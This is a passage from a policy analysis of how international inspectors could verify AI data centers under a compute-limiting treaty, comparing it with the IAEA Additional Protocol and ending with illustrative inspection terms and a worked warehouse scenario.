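|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, permanent monitoring | The treaty's technical body | Declared clusters | None needed | None, because monitoring is continuous | Chips must be off if monitoring cannot give enough assurance |
| Scher and colleagues, challenge inspection | Any member can ask, but the United States and China must both agree | Any suspected site | Credible information about dangerous AI work | Access within 24 hours | No separate rule; general provisions on sanctions and force |
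| Belfield | The International AI Agency | Only the largest clusters | To check whether anybody has tampered with remote monitoring | No period set | No large imports of advanced chips for states that do not comply |
| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors | Data centers with declared chips | To count chips and install cameras | No period set | Outside the study's scope |
| Baker and colleagues | Not specified | Data centers with thousands of AI chips | To check declared uses and rule out undeclared ones | No period set | Others could presume a violation |

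Article 4 of the Additional Protocol makes inspectors wait at least 24 hours for access, whereas the draft agreement requires the state to let them in within 24 hours. An AI agreement could set both a minimum wait, to give the operator time to find an escort, and a maximum, after which the state would be in breach.

The draft is weaker on who decides whether an inspection can happen. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself, and inspections would matter most in those two countries. By contrast, IAEA staff can request complementary access without asking the Board.

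The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. This limit has the weakness that Krieger and Avenhaus found in fixed numbers of visits, because a government that has had its twentieth inspection knows that no more can come until the new year. The limit otherwise seems generous, since only Iran and Japan had more than 20 complementary accesses in 2019.

### Declared data centers and other places

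The protocol's distinction between declared sites and undeclared places would carry over fairly well. Inspectors could visit a registered data center just to check the register, but would need a specific reason to enter an unregistered building such as a warehouse. Drafters would still have to decide how to draw a boundary around chips that work together from several buildings.

The protocol's notice periods fit AI data centers less well, because the shortest ones apply at declared sites, while small undeclared clusters can be emptied fastest. Undeclared locations therefore need either a shorter notice period or a way to stop operators from removing the chips.

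Unlike the protocol, the draft agreement lets other members watch the site, and inspect the people and vehicles that leave it, from the moment the two governments call an inspection. With the exits watched, 24 hours' notice would be tolerable for hardware, though files could still leave over the network.

Inspectors would still have to reach the exits before the chips could be removed. The draft suggests that they should be able to get from an international airport to any declared cluster within 12 hours, not counting their flight into the country. A fast crew could clear out a cluster of 1,024 chips in eight hours, so the rule would probably work only with inspectors who already live in the country.

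### Resident inspectors or short-notice visits

If inspectors lived next to a data center and worked there every day, the two-hour notice for inspectors already on a site would normally apply. They could ask to see another hall at any time, and the operator would never get a day's notice.

Occasional visits could also miss a forbidden training run on a large cluster, because the run could start and finish between the notice and the visit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, 10,000 in 28 hours and 100,000 in less than three hours. The 516,000 chips at a site like Colossus 2 would need about half an hour, even if each were no faster than an H100. If the limit were a hundred times higher, 100,000 chips would need almost 12 days. A visit would then be more likely to coincide with the run, but the operator could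 still pause it.

Permanent on-site inspection already exists in some industries. The American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors on site. These inspectors work for their own government, so a closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to monitor the gates of certain of each other's former missile factories. Inspectors could weigh the lorries that came out and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories.

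An inspector in a data hall cannot see what the chips are computing. Resident inspectors could make sure that nobody unplugs a camera, notice if technicians replaced forty trays in one night, and get to know the staff. But they would still depend on monitoring devices to check the workload, and most of those devices are not ready.

Resident inspectors would also require a large staff. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five inspectors, so two posts at each of 50 sites would take 500. Resident inspectors may become too friendly with the people they are watching, and they have more time than visiting inspectors to learn secrets. It would probably be best to station them only at the largest sites and rely on visits elsewhere.

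### Reasons and explanations

In a data center, the written reasons that the protocol requires would often reveal to the operator which files to delete. If the lead came from an engineer, the government might also use those reasons to identify and arrest the engineer. The draft agreement provides for whistleblower protection and asylum, but it would be safer not to expose the engineer.

The notice could give only the legal ground and the planned activities. The full reasons would go in a sealed document, which the state could read after the visit with the names of sources removed. The state could then still complain if the inspectors had no good reason to come.

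An access right would need a deadline for the state to clear up a question before a visit. Under the draft agreement, a state must acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. Five days is reasonable for a mismatch in a register, since a missing server may be out for repair, but it is much too long for a suspected secret cluster, which a crew could empty in less than a day. At an undeclared place, the state should give its explanation during the visit, and inspectors should draw no conclusion before hearing it.

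### When the secret is also the evidence

Inspectors would count chips under managed access much as they count rotor tubes in a centrifuge workshop. The operator could switch off the screens and hide the layout of a new circuit board, as long as inspectors could read the serial numbers.

Checking a workload is much harder, because the evidence is code, training data and model weights, which are also the operator's most valuable secrets. The draft agreement forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building. They could look at training data only under supervision, with a log to protect information such as health records and bank details. These rules would make it hard to carry a model out on a drive. But inspectors need a computer to examine the files, and neither side would trust one supplied by the other, so both sides would have to check the equipment.

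*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests two more methods for independent audits of AI companies. A few members of the audit team could see the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse material that is too sensitive to share and give the auditors a summary. A company and its auditor could probably agree on such a system, but rival governments would each suspect the other of having tampered with it.

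Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification fundamentally conflict. Article 7 of the protocol puts verification first, since limits on what inspectors see must not defeat the purpose of the visit. Governments might fairly easily accept the same rule for counting chips, but they might prefer no agreement to one that applied it to reading code.

### Owners and cloud tenants

A data center can involve more parties than a workshop. One company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the chips to run a model for its own customers. Any of them might object to a visit, and the company renting the chips could delete its work remotely.

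Settling consent in advance would help. A government could make access a condition for operating a registered cluster, and cloud companies could put the same condition in their contracts. The state would then have little excuse for claiming it was "unable" to provide access. Notice should go to the operator, who should be required to preserve the tenant's files and to avoid warning the tenant until the inspectors are inside. Even so, a right to inspect chips in one country would not let inspectors into a tenant's office in another.

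Under the draft agreement, private owners would keep their chips, but owners of small clusters may have to move them into larger, monitored buildings and use them remotely. Inspectors would then have fewer buildings to visit, with more tenants in each.

### What should follow a refusal

A delay like the one at Varamin would do far more damage at a data center. In half that time, the operator could finish a 90-day training run, copy the model elsewhere, and erase everything on site.

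Baker and colleagues note that states could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, or define it as a violation in itself. This would put pressure on a government that cares about its reputation, but it would not stop the chips from running. Under Belfield's plan, a state that refused access would lose access to new advanced chips. Chips go out of date quickly, so this would soon hurt any state that cannot make its own.

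The most promising rule is the draft agreement's requirement to switch chips off when monitoring cannot give enough assurance. If the rule also applied after a state refused access, the state would gain nothing by stalling, because it could not use the chips while inspectors waited. Outsiders could check fairly well whether the chips at a large site were off, because idle chips give off far less heat.

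A government that refuses entry may also refuse to switch anything off. The remaining options in the draft are sanctions and, if there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. Threatening a government with an air strike for refusing entry would be extremely dangerous, so the milder steps need to come quickly enough to have an effect.

### Objections to letting inspectors in

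Espionage is the most serious objection. Inspectors would remember what they learned about how a rival builds its largest cluster, and some may work for an intelligence service. The draft agreement lets the inspected state approve each inspector, which gives some protection. But a state could also use this power to keep out the most experienced inspectors, as Iran did with IAEA inspectors.

Belfield thinks fears of Chinese espionage, Chinese anger over American chip controls and hostility between the United States and China could keep China out, which would leave an agency of American allies. Such an agency would be easier to set up, but it could not inspect China, the country its members worry about most.

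Companies would worry about trade secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company chooses those outsiders and can sue them. Belfield's inspections would be easier to accept, since inspectors could examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, and only for signs of tampering.

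Armed forces will not want foreign inspectors in their data centers. The draft agreement allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, which Scher and colleagues admit other states may see as unfair. Reduced access also creates the problem that the Netherlands saw in Germany's proposal to protect "classified" information, because a government could move forbidden work into a military building. A cap on the power supply of such buildings would limit how much forbidden work they could hold, and inspectors could check the cap from outside.

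The cost of inspectors is a weak objection at large sites. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3.1 billion. If ten resident inspectors cost $3 million a year in total, their annual cost would be about a thousandth of the price of the chips, though monitoring devices and interrupted work would add to it. For a cluster worth $500,000, the cost of even one visit by a foreign team might be too high relative to the cluster's value.

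Finding qualified inspectors would be harder than paying for them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and an inspectorate would have to compete with those companies for staff. Technicians could do most of the work, such as counting chips and checking seals, but workload checks need specialists, many of whom will have worked for a company they would inspect. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, but these would shrink the pool further.

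### Whether such visits are feasible now

Ansari rates physical inspection of data centers as deployable today, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. Brundage and colleagues seem to disagree. They define four levels of assurance for AI audits, say the best current practice reaches only the lowest, and call the top two "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". According to Ansari, the highest level includes short-notice inspections of physical facilities.

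The disagreement is mostly about what a visit has to establish. Ansari rates whether people can enter a building and check what is there, which they clearly can. Brundage and colleagues' highest level requires auditors to be able to rule out any significant deception by the company. It also includes continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample hardware, so short notice may not be what makes it infeasible. Ansari accepts that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It therefore looks feasible now to count chips on a short-notice visit, but not to use a visit to establish reliably what the chips have been computing.

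Brundage and colleagues want leading companies to take part in early trials of the higher levels. In one useful trial, an operator could remove 14 racks from a hall, hide a training job among ordinary work, and see whether inspectors who arrive on two hours' notice detect the missing racks or the hidden job.

### An illustrative set of terms

The terms below are illustrative and assume an agreement that limits large training runs and requires states to register every cluster above a small size. The notice periods are guesses based on how quickly crews could remove hardware. They run day and night, unlike those of the Additional Protocol, because data centers operate around the clock.

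| Term | Registered site with over 10,000 chips | Smaller registered site | Unregistered place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a visit | Resident inspectors | The agency | The agency, without a vote by governments |
| Grounds | None needed | None needed | A specific question, from any source |
| Earliest entry | 15 minutes after the request | 24 hours after notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there | Two hours after notice |
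| Latest entry | Two hours after the request | 36 hours after notice, or four hours if inspectors are already there | Six hours after notice |
| Until entry | Cameras and meters keep recording | The operator preserves logs and moves no hardware | Inspectors watch the exits |
| What inspectors may do | Count chips, check monitoring devices, compare records with declared work | The same | Look around, count chips, read serial numbers, seal rooms |
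| Time to explain | Five days | Five days | During the visit |
| After a refusal | Chips off until inspectors are in | The same | Presumed violation; other states stop chip deliveries |

Suppose a former employee tells the agency that an unregistered warehouse holds 128 servers with eight AI chips each. Two inspectors live in the capital, a two-hour drive away.

- Friday, 20:00: The inspectors set off. The government has them followed and guesses where they are going, and the owner's crews start loading servers onto a lorry.
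- 22:00: The inspectors reach the warehouse, and the agency sends its written notice. At the faster rate estimated earlier, the crews have removed 32 servers. From now on, nothing can leave without the inspectors noticing.
- Midnight: The inspectors can insist on going in.
- Saturday, 04:00: If the door is still closed, the state is in breach.

Under the Additional Protocol's rules, the same notice would have let the inspectors in at 08:00 on Monday, 58 hours after it was sent, and they would have had no right to search the lorries. In this example, they find at least 96 servers with 768 chips. The state never registered the servers, so their presence is a violation, and nobody has to prove what they were computing. But the owner has had hours to erase the drives and send a copy of the model abroad, so the inspectors may never learn what the model was.
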